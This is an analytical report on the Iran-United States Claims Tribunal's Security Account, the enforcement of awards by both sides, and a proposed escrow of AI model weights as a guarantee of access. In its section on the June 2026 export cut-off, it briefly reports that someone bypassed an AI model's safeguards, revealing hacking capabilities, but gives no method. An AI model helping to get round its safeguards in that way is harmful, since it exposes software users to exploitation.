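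During a hearing over Iranian military property, held between September 2005 and March 2007, the United States stated the account's balance. Iran asked the Tribunal to strike the statement. The Tribunal did so in its July 2009 award because the balance had no bearing on that case, and the award does not repeat the figure. Iran's objection suggests that the account was still short, but this is weak evidence, because a party may object to an irrelevant statement whatever its content.

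The account's balance can be roughly estimated for March 2001. The depositary held about $254 million on 5 November 1992, received $15 million in 1996, and paid Americans up to $224 million between November 1992 and March 2001. That leaves about $45 million, plus any interest that Iran transferred in and any other deposits. Official reports gave the same total for payments a year later, so the balance had probably changed little by then. If the estimate is close, the account had fallen to about a tenth of its required minimum, and Iran would have had to deposit roughly $455 million to refill it.

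The account's balance since 2004 is unclear. A later figure is most likely to appear in the reports of De Nederlandsche Bank, which manages the company holding the money, or in the State Department's digests of its legal practice.

### What the governments are still arguing about

Most of the remaining cases are Iran's claims against the United States, so the account could not pay an award in them even if it were full. The largest group concerns military equipment that Iran bought under the Shah and never received. Wolters Kluwer's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*, a two-part post by a former legal adviser to the Tribunal's President, sets out the parts of Case B1 as they stood in early 2016:

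| Part of Case B1 | Subject | Amount Iran claimed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | Refund for aircraft spare parts | Not reported | Settled for $7.8 million |
| Claims 2 and 3 | Items billed but, Iran says, never delivered | $1,429 million for Claim 3 | None reported |
| Claim 4 | Equipment sent to the United States for repair and not returned | $143 million for replacement value, plus interest | Settled, probably for $278 million |
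| Claim 5 | 332 allegedly defective Bell helicopters | $241 million, plus interest | Dismissed in June 1988 |
| Claim 6 | Non-delivery | $5 billion, reportedly | None reported |

The second part of the Wolters Kluwer post attributes the $278 million to Claim 5. This is probably an error, because the first part reports that the Tribunal dismissed Claim 5 and the parties settled Claim 4.

In August 1988, before Claim 4 was settled, the Tribunal made a ruling on it that shaped the later cases. The United States had promised in the General Declaration to return Iranian property "subject to the provisions of U.S. law" in force before the freeze, and that law allowed it to refuse export licences for weapons. The Tribunal held that the refusal was lawful but that the United States had an implied duty to compensate Iran. It applied the same rule in 1992 to property held by private American firms.

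Iran then sought about $2.2 billion for other military goods held by private American parties. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award, Award No. 601-A3/A8/A9/A14/B61-FT* describes 61 claims covering weapons, aeronautical and communications equipment, intelligence systems and plans for military sites. The Tribunal heard them over sixty days and ruled in July 2009. It accepted that the duty to compensate was binding but awarded Iran nothing, because Iran had not proved that the refusal had changed its financial position.

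The United States had argued that Iran never had a right to export the goods without a licence, and that it could still have sold them within the United States. Iran replied that a promise to restore its financial position would be an "empty shell" if it produced no compensation in this case. The American argument is consistent with the promise to restore Iran's earlier position, since Iran had needed a licence then too. But it would give the implied duty very little effect in the cases for which the Tribunal had devised it. Iran challenged two arbitrators in the majority and asked the Tribunal to revise the award. The challenges failed, and in July 2011 the Tribunal unanimously refused the request, finding that it had no inherent power to revise its awards.

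The Tribunal works through these disputes very slowly. When Judge Brower resigned, he cited an estimate of five years for each remaining case. The Wolters Kluwer post counted about 14 remaining cases or parts of cases and estimated about 70 more years of work. Even that may have been optimistic, because the Tribunal held hearings in the largest remaining case in 2019 and was still deliberating, according to a *Times* article that Mondaq reproduced in early 2026. The Tribunal did rule on part of another case in 2020, ordering the United States to pay Iran about $29 million and return some property.

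### The settlement of January 2016

On 17 January 2016 the two governments settled one of Iran's largest claims. The United States agreed to return $400 million that Iran had paid into a trust account for military purchases, and to add $1.3 billion in interest. The governments did not release the full terms, but Wolters Kluwer concluded that the settlement probably covered all or part of Case B1, the only remaining case that involved military sales and a trust account for them.

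The trust account had also given the United States some protection for its counterclaim. In the dispute over Claim 4, the United States asked the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1988) to have any compensation credited to this account rather than paid directly to Iran, partly because the counterclaim was still pending. Money kept there would have remained under American control if the counterclaim succeeded. The United States gave up that protection when it returned the $400 million.

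It is unclear whether the United States also gave up the counterclaim. Case B1 itself seems to have survived the settlement. A 2024 special issue of the *Iranian Journal of International and Comparative Law* includes an article on the Tribunal's rules of evidence and their impact on the case, and the undelivered goods in Claims 2, 3 and 6 would fit the description of the large case heard in 2019. If the United States did abandon the counterclaim, the last known obstacle to closing the account disappeared in 2016, and Iran could have asked for the remaining money. No certification is known since then, which is weak evidence that the counterclaim is still pending.

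The settlement bypassed the Security Account because the United States was paying Iran, and the account was set up to pay awards against Iran. The two governments could have agreed to divert part of the payment into the account, as they had done with the settlements of 1990 and 1996. The United States had no authority to do so without Iran's consent, because the Tribunal had refused in 2000 to let it pay awards owed to Iran into the account. The $1.7 billion was more than three times the minimum balance, so a fairly small share would have ended the default. But by 2016 the United States had no private claimants left to protect, and Iran would have been tying up money it could otherwise spend.

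The United States delivered the $400 million in cash because U.S. sanctions made an ordinary transfer difficult. The payment came at almost the same time as Iran's release of five American prisoners, and Republicans accused the Obama administration of paying a ransom. The 1981 exchange had openly tied the money to the hostages' departure. The 2016 payment settled a claim that Iran had filed 35 years earlier, but its timing made the payment and the prisoner release hard to present to the public as separate transactions.

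### Sanctions and other creditors

The cash delivery shows that sanctions could obstruct even a payment that Washington wanted to make. Sanctions may have caused a similar problem for the Security Account. The Dutch notes of 1981 protect its money from courts, but they do not oblige commercial banks to accept deposits connected with Iran, and the depositary may need those banks to earn interest. It is unclear whether the depositary had trouble placing the money, or whether sanctions delayed payments towards the Tribunal's running costs.

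Another risk came from people who held American court judgments against Iran for terrorism. They looked for Iranian assets wherever they could, including money Iran had won in arbitration. The US Department of Justice's brief in one such case, *Ministry of Def. & Support for the Armed Forces*, concerns an award that Iran's defence ministry won in 1997 against Cubic, an American military contractor. Dariush Elahi, who held one of the judgments against Iran, wanted the money Cubic owed Iran to go towards paying it.

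The Security Account was much harder for creditors to reach than Cubic's debt, because it was immune from attachment in the Netherlands and the United States. It is unclear whether any judgment holder tried anyway. The protection would probably weaken when the account closed, because the remaining money would then become ordinary Iranian property, which creditors could pursue in any country whose courts allowed it.

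### War and Case A34

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States attacked Iran in a war that lasted 12 days, during which American forces bombed three nuclear sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and ended in a ceasefire that Pakistan mediated. *Iranian courts demand US pay $290 billion for decades-long hostile actions* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, gives the second war's length as 40 days.

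Iran filed Case A34 against the United States in early 2026. The case rests on Paragraph 1 of the General Declaration, in which the United States pledged not to intervene "directly or indirectly, politically or militarily" in Iran's internal affairs. Iran complains of economic sanctions, threats of force and the attacks on its nuclear facilities. It wants the Tribunal to find a breach, order an end to the interference, require assurances against repetition and award full compensation.

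Reports disagree about which war the case concerns:

- VOI's *Iran Files Lawsuit Against the US to Arbitrate Court*, citing the Iranian judiciary's news agency Mizan, dates the filing to February–March 2026 and the military operation to June 2025.
- ABNA's *Iran Sues the United States at the Hague Arbitration Court* places "the 12-day war" in February/March 2026.
- HispanTV, an Iranian state channel, dates the registration to March 2026 and the 12-day war to June 2026.

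The first version is almost certainly right, because only the war of June 2025 lasted 12 days. ABNA seems to have given the filing date as the date of the war. The "February/March" may be a translation of Esfand, the Iranian month that runs from about 20 February to 20 March. If Iran filed the case in March, the second war had already begun, so Iran may have included complaints about that war or may add them later. The details of its claim are not public.

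Iran could still file because no deadline applies to such disputes, and it had fewer alternatives than before. As Doughty Street Chambers' *Case A-34* explains, the United States withdrew in 2018 from the 1955 treaty of friendship that Iran had used to sue it at the International Court of Justice. The Tribunal was one of the few international bodies that could still hear an Iranian claim against the United States without new American consent.

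The American defence will probably resemble the one in Case A30, which Iran brought in 1996 over sanctions and alleged covert operations. There, the United States argued that Paragraph 1 was a statement of policy, not a binding obligation, and that it covered only Iran's internal affairs. Its *Statement of Defense* added that Iran's own unlawful conduct abroad barred it from bringing the claim.

The United States may find it harder this time to argue that it did not intervene in Iran's internal affairs. It can describe the bombing of nuclear sites as a matter of international security, but Doughty Street Chambers notes that this becomes more difficult if any of its actions aimed to change Iran's government. Iran will also have less trouble proving what happened, because American officials spoke publicly about the military operations, while Case A30 depends on alleged secret operations.

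The Tribunal is unlikely to rule for many years. It takes the disputes between the governments roughly in order, and Case A30 is still waiting after three decades. For now, the filing is mainly a diplomatic move that gives Iran another claim it could offer to drop in a wider settlement.

The governments came close to such a settlement in June 2026, when they signed a memorandum to end the conflict. It called for Washington and its regional partners to draw up a plan worth at least $300 billion for Iran's reconstruction. According to Ta Nea's *Η Τεχεράνη αξιώνει από τις ΗΠΑ αποζημιώσεις ύψους 290 δισεκατομμυρίων δολαρίων*, a Greek newspaper report of 23 November, the agreement collapsed over the summer and talks have been deadlocked since. It is unclear whether the memorandum dealt with the Tribunal's cases. As reported, the reconstruction term committed the United States to prepare a plan,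 whereas in January 1981 a third country's central bank held billions of dollars in its own name before the hostages left.

The Tribunal continued to operate after the bombing of 2025 and the start of the 2026 war. The article in *The Times* described nine members still at work in The Hague shortly before that war, and Doughty Street Chambers treated the Tribunal as a functioning court after Iran filed Case A34. Neither government appears to have withdrawn by December 2026.

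Case A34 cannot itself keep the Security Account open, since any compensation would come from the United States. But it supports Judge Mosk's warning in Case A28 that the account might have to cover disputes nobody had yet brought. If the United States brought a new dispute seeking money from Iran, the President would have to wait for that award too before closing the account.

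## Awards with no fund behind them

The Security Account paid only awards against Iran. When Iran won, it had no such fund to draw on and had to collect from the loser or ask a national court for help. Iran's attempts to collect give a rough idea of how American winners might have fared without the account.

Iran could not bring its own claims against American companies at the Tribunal, but it could file counterclaims when they sued, and sometimes the company ended up owing it money. In July 1985, in Case A21, Iran asked the Tribunal to rule that the US government must pay any award that an American company left unpaid. The Tribunal refused in 1987, but held that each government had to provide a way to enforce awards in its own courts, on terms at least as favourable as those for other foreign arbitral awards. A government would breach the Algiers Declarations if its courts refused to enforce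 an award or unduly delayed enforcement. Iran therefore had to enforce unpaid awards through American courts, like any other foreign holder of an award, while American winners could collect from a billion-dollar deposit.

### Gould and the way into American courts

The first important test involved Hoffman Electric Corporation, which had agreed in the early 1970s to supply and install military equipment for Iran. Hoffman sued Iran in California in 1980 and attached Iranian assets, then lost the attachment and took its claims to the Tribunal. Iran counterclaimed for more than $80 million. After setting off what each side owed, the Tribunal ordered Gould Marketing, into which Hoffman had merged, to pay Iran $3,640,247.13 and make 23 radios and other equipment available to it.

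Gould did not pay, and Iran asked a federal court in California to enforce the award. Gould argued that Iran could not sue there because the United States did not formally recognise Iran's government. The court rejected this argument, relying on a US government statement supporting Iran's access to the courts. The US government had good reason to take Iran's side because, under Case A21, the United States would be in breach if its courts turned Iran away.

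Gould's main objections concerned the New York Convention of 1958, the treaty under which national courts enforce foreign arbitral awards. Gould argued that the Convention covers only awards based on a written agreement between the parties, and that it had never signed one with Iran. Writing for the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit in *Ministry of Defense of Islamic Republic of Iran v. Gould Inc*, O'Scannlain (1989) gave two answers. The President had made the agreement on Gould's behalf when the United States accepted the Algiers Accords, and Gould had also ratified it by filing a claim. The second answer is weak, because the President had suspended Hoffman's lawsuit and left it no other forum.

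Gould also argued that the Convention applies only to awards made under some country's arbitration law, while the Tribunal worked under international law. The court called this a close question but ruled for Iran. Gould had cited a 1986 English decision, *Dallal v. Bank Mellat*, in which the judge suggested in passing that the Tribunal's proceedings were void under Dutch law. If the Security Account had run out, American winners pursuing Iranian property in foreign courts could have faced the same objections.

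The ruling of October 1989 established only that the court could hear Iran's petition. The district court then confirmed the award but changed the part about the equipment. The Ninth Circuit upheld part of that decision and set part of it aside (O'Scannlain, *Case regarding foreign arbitral award*). It also agreed that a related company, Gould Inc., was not liable for the debt. *Ministry of Defence of the Islamic Republic of Iran v. Gould Inc* (2021), a law report, dates this second ruling to 30 June 1992, seven years after the award, give or take a few weeks. It is unclear when Iran received the money. The radios were a separate problem, because the United States had refused a licence to export them in 1981 and had put Iran on its list of state supporters of terrorism in 1984.

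### Avco's invoices

From 1976, Avco Corporation had contracts to repair and replace helicopter engines for two Iranian state companies. It filed a claim with the Tribunal in January 1982, much of it based on thousands of pages of invoices. At a conference in May 1985, which neither Iran's lawyers nor the Iranian judge attended, Avco's lawyer asked whether the Tribunal wanted the invoices or an auditor's certificate. Judge Mangård, who was presiding, said the judges would not be enthusiastic about "kilos and kilos of invoices" and preferred the certificate. Avco hired the accountants Arthur Young, who checked its ledgers against the invoices and found one discrepancy, of $240.14.

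Mangård had resigned by the hearing in September 1986. Parviz Ansari, the Iranian judge, asked why Avco had not submitted the invoices, and Avco's lawyer explained what had happened at the conference. Nobody told the lawyer that the Tribunal now wanted them. In July 1988 the Tribunal rejected the parts of the claim that relied on the invoices because an affidavit and a certified list of invoices were not enough proof. After offsetting the remaining claims and counterclaims, the Tribunal found that Avco owed the Iranian companies $3,513,086. Judge Brower, the only member of the panel who had been at the conference, dissented on the invoices.

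The Iranian companies went to a federal court in Connecticut, which ruled for Avco in December 1991 after they failed to oppose its motion in time. They appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, arguing that the Claims Settlement Declaration, which makes awards "final and binding", barred an American court from considering any defence.

Writing for a two-to-one majority in *Iran Aircraft Industries v. Avco*, Lumbard (1992) rejected the argument. In his view, the words prevented a court from retrying the dispute, but the New York Convention still let it refuse to enforce an award if the losing party had been "unable to present his case". Under Case A21, Iran's awards were to be treated as favourably as other foreign awards, which were open to the same defence. The majority found that the Tribunal had misled Avco, "however unwittingly", about the evidence Avco needed to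 present.

Judge Cardamone dissented. He thought a brief exchange at a conference was not a ruling, and that Ansari's questions had put Avco on notice. Avco could have offered the invoices then, but its lawyer said it had chosen to rely on the audit. Cardamone also pointed out that no court, American or foreign, appeared to have refused an award under this exception because arbitrators had failed to consider certain evidence. The majority was probably right that the hearing was unfair, because Avco had followed the chairman's advice and one judge's question sixteen months later was not an adequate warning.

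The case also shows a drawback of paying from a fund. Avco kept its money while a court considered its complaint. If the Tribunal had misled an Iranian agency in the same way and then ruled against it, the President would have notified Algeria and the depositary would have paid. Iran could have complained to the Dutch courts, but the claimant would already have had the money.

### Case A27

The Tribunal later dated the American breach over Avco to 24 November 1992. On 5 November, the depositary had sent Iran the notice of a shortfall that Iran ignored. From that month, both governments were failing to give full effect to the Tribunal's awards, Iran by leaving the account short and the United States through its courts.

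Iran brought Case A27 over the refusal, and the Tribunal ruled in its favour in June 1998. Quimbee's case summary, *Islamic Republic of Iran v. The United States of America*, describes the underlying duty as one to treat the Tribunal's awards as valid and enforceable in each country. The Tribunal also relied on Case A21, which had already established that a refusal to implement an award would put the government in breach. A government that promises enforcement is responsible for what its courts do, so the United States was in breach even though the judges who refused were independent and the government had supported Iran's access to the courts in Gould.

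The Tribunal ordered the United States to pay what Avco had owed, with interest. *Concurring Opinion of Koorosh H. Ameli* (1998) gives the rates as 10 per cent a year from the original award to November 1992 and about 5 per cent afterwards. With simple interest, the debt was about $5.04 million at the time of the breach. By June 1998 it was between $6.0 million and $6.4 million, depending on whether the later interest ran on the original sum or on the total.

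The United States paid, and the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Award on Agreed Terms* (2001) records a settlement between Avco and Iran that acknowledges the payment. Judge Mosk was probably referring to this payment when he cited prompt payment by the United States in Case A28.

Iran did better in Case A27 than the United States did in Case A28, partly because its loss was easier to measure. Paragraph 17 of the General Declaration allows the Tribunal to award damages for a breach. Iran had lost an award of a known amount, but the United States could not quantify any loss from the missing refill.

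Even so, Iran did not recover everything. The Tribunal refused to reimburse its legal expenses in the Second Circuit. Ameli agreed with the award as a whole but objected to this refusal because of what it meant for smaller debts. Iran also held 24 awards of legal costs against American claimants, averaging $15,000 each, or about $360,000 in total. The Tribunal would not make the United States pay them because Iran had not yet tried to enforce them in American courts. Ameli argued that enforcing each award would cost more than it was worth, so the debtors had a "free ticket" not to pay. American winners of small awards avoided this problem because they were paid from the Security Account, and the deduction for using it was a percentage of the award.

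In 2001, Avco agreed to pay Iran another $1.2 million to end their remaining disputes. Because no custodian held the money, the settlement needed careful payment terms. Avco had to send a bank cheque through the American agent to the Iranian agent in The Hague, to arrive within three business days of the Tribunal recording the settlement. If the cheque was late, or the money did not arrive within 60 days of the cheque's delivery, the settlement would be void and the Tribunal would resume the case. An American company settling with Iran could instead rely on the Dutch depositary for payment.

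Avco still held Iranian engines and parts that it could not export without a licence, and the US government had taken seven of the engines in 1985. Avco promised to seek licences for the rest and, if it could not get them, to store the goods free of charge in Connecticut for four years. Iran reserved its right to claim their value from the United States in Case B61. It later won nothing in that case.

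### The award of 2020

Iran's more recent success concerned non-military property that it said the United States had failed to transfer after the Algiers Accords. On 10 March 2020 the Tribunal issued Award No. 604, ordering the United States to pay about $29 million and return some of the property, including a Stradivarius violin. In *Separate Opinion of Judge O. Thomas Johnson*, Johnson (2020) largely agreed that the United States was liable but disagreed about damages in five of the claims, including the one over the violin.

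Accounts differ on whether the United States complied. Hiyaw, a news site, relayed a report by Iran's official news agency that the United States had deposited $43 million, including interest, in Iran's account at a Dutch bank. The article is undated but includes a social media post from 9 October 2023, so the deposit probably came that autumn. In early 2026, the legal commentary on Mondaq called it unclear whether, and how fully, the United States had complied.

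The United States most likely paid the money, but whether the property was returned remains uncertain. The Iranian government's legal office reported the deposit, and it would have had little reason to announce a payment by its opponent that had not been made. The commentary contains no denial of the payment, and compliance with this award required more than money. But no American confirmation is known, and the Iranian statement did not mention the violin.

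The larger figure is also plausible, though interest since the award cannot explain all of the increase. Simple interest would have had to exceed 13 per cent a year to turn $29 million into $43 million between March 2020 and October 2023, so the $29 million probably excluded interest from earlier years. The Dutch account was probably not the Security Account, which was in the name of Algeria's central bank.

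### Creditors outside the Tribunal

People with American court judgments against Iran for terrorism have had no fund of this kind either. Arutz Sheva, an Israeli news outlet, puts those judgments at more than $5 billion and reports that Iran has never paid them. Creditors have had to find Iranian property in the United States and persuade courts to hand it over.

One such search ended in 2026, when hundreds of victims won approval to share $318 million from the sale of a 36-storey tower in Manhattan. The Islamic Republic had taken control of a charity founded under the Shah and formed a partnership with the state-owned Bank Melli, which sent tens of millions of dollars in rent to Tehran through shell companies. American authorities pursued the property for almost two decades. The recipients include families of people killed in the 2001 bombing of a Jerusalem restaurant. The $318 million is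 at most about 6 per cent of the total judgments, although creditors have also collected from other Iranian assets.

These creditors were also a risk to Iran when it won an award. Dariush Elahi, for example, tried to collect the award Iran had won against Cubic in a commercial arbitration outside the Tribunal. The U.S. Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that he had earlier accepted payment under a federal law of 2000, which required him to give up claims to certain assets at issue before international tribunals. Enforcement of the award itself was still in dispute in December 2011, when the Ninth Circuit held in *Ministry of Defense of Iran v. Cubic Defense* (Fisher, 2011) that confirming it would not violate American public policy. This was also the US government's position.

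In 2016 Iran went to the International Court of Justice to challenge the seizure of its assets, in a case called *Certain Iranian Assets*. On 30 March 2023 the Court found that the United States had violated the 1955 treaty of friendship and owed compensation. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Sebutinde* argues that American courts were entitled to look behind the separate legal identity of Iranian state companies, and that Iran had not proved unfair treatment.

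The Court gave the two governments two years to agree on the amount, and they failed. Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, reports that the Court then set deadlines of 25 November 2026 for Iran's written argument and 25 August 2027 for the American reply. The Court may hold hearings after that, so Iran is unlikely to receive any money under the judgment before 2028.

### How far the comparison goes

An American winner at the Tribunal usually waited a few weeks for the President's notice and then for the bank transfers. The other cases took years:

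| Decision | Debtor | Sum | Time to payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gould award, by July 1985 | American company | $3.6 million and equipment | About seven years of litigation or more; payment unclear |
| Avco award, July 1988 | American company | $3.5 million | About 10 to 13 years; the US government paid |
| Award No. 604, March 2020 | US government | About $29 million and property | About three and a half years, by Iran's account |
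| *Certain Iranian Assets*, March 2023 | US government | Not yet fixed | Unpaid in late 2026 |
| Terrorism judgments | Iran | More than $5 billion | Almost two decades for the Manhattan tower |

The Security Account does not explain the whole difference. A private company with a grievance about its hearing has different reasons to resist payment than a government under sanctions. The terrorism judgments are also far larger than most of the Tribunal's awards, and Iran never accepted the authority of the courts that issued them. In *Certain Iranian Assets*, nobody yet knows how much the United States owes, so a deposit would not have produced a payment. These disputes also left a public record, whereas a company that simply paid Iran would have left much less of one.

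Gould and Avco are the closest comparisons, because the same Tribunal made the awards under the same rules. In both, Iran had to ask a court to take money from a debtor who still held it, and the debtor could use the hearing to raise new objections. A funded account removes this stage. The two cases are good evidence that holding money in advance speeds up collection, but they cannot show by how much. They also cannot show how much of the $2.5 billion paid to Americans would eventually have come from Iran without the account.

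### The argument over equal treatment

Iran regarded the arrangement as unfair. In Case A28 it complained that the United States had given no guarantee in return for the Security Account. In Case A21 it had tried to obtain one by interpretation, with the US Treasury as guarantor for American companies.

The United States argued that Iran had put up the security in exchange for the return of its assets. Lumbard puts the assets to be returned at some $12 billion, but the transfers of January and August 1981 left Iran only about $3.9 billion to spend that year, after its lenders and the Security Account received their shares. Iran still benefited from having its debts repaid, but the exchange was less generous than it appears from the $12 billion total.

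The exchange was a reasonable bargain. Iran had itself proposed the size of the guarantee, and the two sides faced different risks. American companies kept their property in the United States, where Iran could ask the courts to enforce an award. Once the freeze ended, Iran could move its property almost anywhere, so its creditors needed some of it set aside.

This defence of the arrangement assumes that American courts would enforce Iran's awards. Avco showed that they might not, and Case A27 then gave Iran part of what it had sought in Case A21 by making the US government pay when its courts refused enforcement. But Iran first had to lose in the American courts, bring a second case at the Tribunal, and pay its own legal expenses, which made small awards hardly worth pursuing. An American guarantee from the start would have spared Iran the extra litigation at little cost to the United States,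 which could have recovered the money from the companies that owed it.

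## What changes when the deposit is model weights

American claimants who won awards collected quickly because the money had left Iran's control before the Tribunal made any awards. A state that relies on another country's AI has no such protection. It normally has hosted access, which means the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and users send requests over the internet. The developer can stop answering at any time, and its government can order it to. If the state lost access under a weight escrow, the custodian would either hand over its copy of the weights or run the model for the state.

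This guarantee would matter most to a state that had agreed to stop developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) in return for access to another state's. It would give up its own programme at the start but receive that access over many years. Restarting would be expensive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites estimates that the cost of training a leading model has grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, and 3.5 times a year since 2020. At those rates, after a two-year stop, training a leading model would cost the state six to twelve times as much as before. It could still rebuild an older model cheaply, but that model would no longer be among the most capable.

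### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for the more specialised model. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

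Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and that their contracts gave them no remedy. The department had published no criteria for the decision. According to press reports, it acted because someone had bypassed the models' safeguards, which exposed the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

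The policy had already changed twice in the previous eighteen months. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers, with preferential access for eighteen close allies. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, before its main obligations took effect. A dependent state therefore has to consider what both the government making the promise and its successors will do.

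Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate standing assurances, including published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, remedies, and exemptions for allies. These would help, but the state that made the assurances could also break them. In their own example, the possibility that the United States might deny GPS service in a crisis was enough for Europe to build Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

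An escrow would do little about an interruption this short. Access returned within three weeks, while Case A28 took more than seven years from filing to decision. Even a much faster tribunal might not have ruled in time. Weight escrow is better suited to a long cut-off, which would also do the most harm to a state without its own frontier AI.

### Published proposals

The underlying bargain, restraint in return for benefits, is an old idea in arms control. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that security agreements often offer benefits to persuade states to join or stay. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) applies this to AI by proposing a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would give members access to safe technology if they accepted stricter rules or limits on military AI. *Sharing the AI Windfall* goes further and suggests that the United States share some defensive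 models with rival states in exchange for credible commitments to stop certain high-risk development.

Proposals differ in what they would share. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, distinguishes between sharing resources, access and profits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out two ways to share a model trained on a jointly owned computing cluster. Users in member states could have hosted access to the model, or the project could transfer it to a licensed body in each state, which would serve users there. Transfer would protect members against a later cut-off because the weights would already be in their territory, but it would also put the weights in many more places from the first day.

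The closest published proposal to a weight escrow concerns other kinds of property. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of their more speculative options is for it to deposit money, other assets or computing resources with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its word. They identify three difficulties:

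- If the deposit goes back on a fixed date, the depositor can wait for that date and then break its promise.
- A sum large enough to deter a country made rich by AI may be politically impossible to deposit today.
- A country with powerful AI might simply take the deposit back by force.

The Security Account addressed the first difficulty by letting Iran recover the money only after it had satisfied every award. It addressed the second with a fixed minimum balance, which was easy to check but stopped constraining Iran once refilling the account became expensive. The third was unlikely to arise in 1981, because the money was in the Netherlands and Iran had no realistic way to seize it.

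Patell and Guest's deposit would also differ in purpose, because forfeiture would punish the depositor, whereas the Security Account compensated the people Iran owed. Releasing model weights could do both, because the depositor would lose exclusive control of the model and the dependent state would regain use of it. There appears to be no published work comparing weight escrow with the Security Account, so the parallels below are untested.

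### Who stands where

The AI-leading state would have Iran's role, because it would have to make the deposit and keep it adequate. The access-dependent states would have the role of the American claimants.

| Role | Security Account | Weight escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Depositor | Iran | The AI-leading state |
| Beneficiaries | Americans with claims against Iran | States that depend on its models |
| Arbitrator | The Tribunal | A body that decides whether a cut-off broke the agreement |
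| Escrow agent | Central Bank of Algeria | A neutral party that orders the release |
| Depositary | N.V. Settlement Bank | A secure data centre that stores the weights and can run them |
| Release trigger | An award | A finding that access ended wrongfully |
| Upkeep | Refills to $500 million | New weights when the old ones fall behind |

The comparison with the Security Account is weakest at the first deposit. Iran made that deposit from frozen money that it could not otherwise have reached. Model weights start out on computers controlled by the depositor's own companies, where no dependent state can freeze them. Even the first deposit of weights would therefore depend on the depositor's cooperation, as Iran's later refills of the account did. Those refills stopped in 1992.

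Iran had to find new money to refill the account, while an AI-leading state would only have to copy a file. Its reluctance would come from the risk that someone might steal the copy, and from the companies that own the weights, which would want compensation or protection.

Dependent states have some leverage. Woodward and Rogoyski point to the Dutch company ASML, which leads the world in the machines that make advanced chips, and to Taiwan's dominance in manufacturing the chips themselves. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could insist that the weights be in escrow before they gave up anything in return, much as Iran released the hostages only once the money was in London. Most dependent states have no comparable asset and would have to negotiate as a group.

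### A deposit that anyone can copy

If the Dutch depositary had paid $3 million by mistake, the recipient could have undone the mistake by returning the money. A recipient of model weights can return the file but keep a copy, and because nobody can verify that every copy is gone, a wrongful release is permanent.

Copying also helps, because a release does not use up the deposit. One copy can serve every dependent state, and no minimum balance is needed to protect later claimants. Early claimants on the Security Account could in principle have emptied it.

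Model weights are hard to divide. The Tribunal could award a small sum for a small breach, but a custodian that releases the weights releases the whole model. If the depositor slowed a dependent state's service for a week, releasing the depositor's best model would be far out of proportion to the breach. Arbitrators would probably hesitate to order it, and the depositor could exploit that hesitation by committing breaches that each seemed too minor to justify a release.

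The depositor also keeps its own copy of the weights. Iran stood to get its remaining money back when the escrow closed, but an AI-leading state would have had the use of its weights all along and would gain only relief from the risk of release. That risk might be enough to deter a breach, but the depositor would lose very little by letting the deposited weights become outdated.

### Checking what the custodian has received

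The Dutch depositary knew what it held as soon as a transfer arrived, because dollars are interchangeable. A custodian that receives a file of weights cannot tell by looking at it whether it contains the promised model, an older one or a deliberately weakened copy. A digital fingerprint of the file would show whether anyone altered it later, but not whether it was the right file when deposited.

Benchmark scores would reveal a substituted model only if it were much weaker than the one promised. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into an index of general capability. Claude Fable 5, the leader in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of roughly 159 to 166. GPT-5.5 Pro, released seven weeks earlier, scored 161.7, which is within that interval. If a depositor promised Claude Fable 5 and delivered a model that performed like GPT-5.5 Pro, the score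 alone would not reveal the difference.

A better test would be to give the deposited model and the hosted service the same questions and compare the answers. The custodian would need enough computing power to run the model, and the depositor would have to switch off the hosted version's filters and added instructions, since these change its answers. Even a close match would not rule out a fault that appears only under rare conditions. The custodian would have to repeat the test for each new deposit.

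### How quickly the weights age

Weights earn no interest, unlike the money in the Security Account, and they lose value as other models improve. On Epoch AI's index, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is close to the gap between o3-pro, which led in June 2025, and Claude Fable 5 a year later.

The lead also changes often. Epoch AI's scores show a new model taking first place 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, about once every seven weeks. Only nine of those changes moved the lead between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the other eight, OpenAI overtook its own earlier model. Some of the leads were smaller than the margin of error. Still, a promise to deposit "the leading model" would have required weights from all three companies.

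For a dependent state, the more useful comparison is with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Once one of these matches the deposit, the escrow protects nothing that the state could not get for free. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. Those two figures give different answers:

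- By the time lag, a free model matches a newly released leading model after about 4 months.
- By the point gap, it takes about 7 months, because 8 points at 14 points a year is 8 ÷ 14 × 12, or 6.9.

The results for individual models support the longer estimate. The table lists every model that led the index between August 2025 and March 2026 and shows when an open model reached its score.

| Leading closed model | Released | Open model that matched it | Time ahead |
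|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | About 6 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | About 8 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | About 7½ months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Nearly 6 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None by 1 September 2026 | Nearly 6 months or more |

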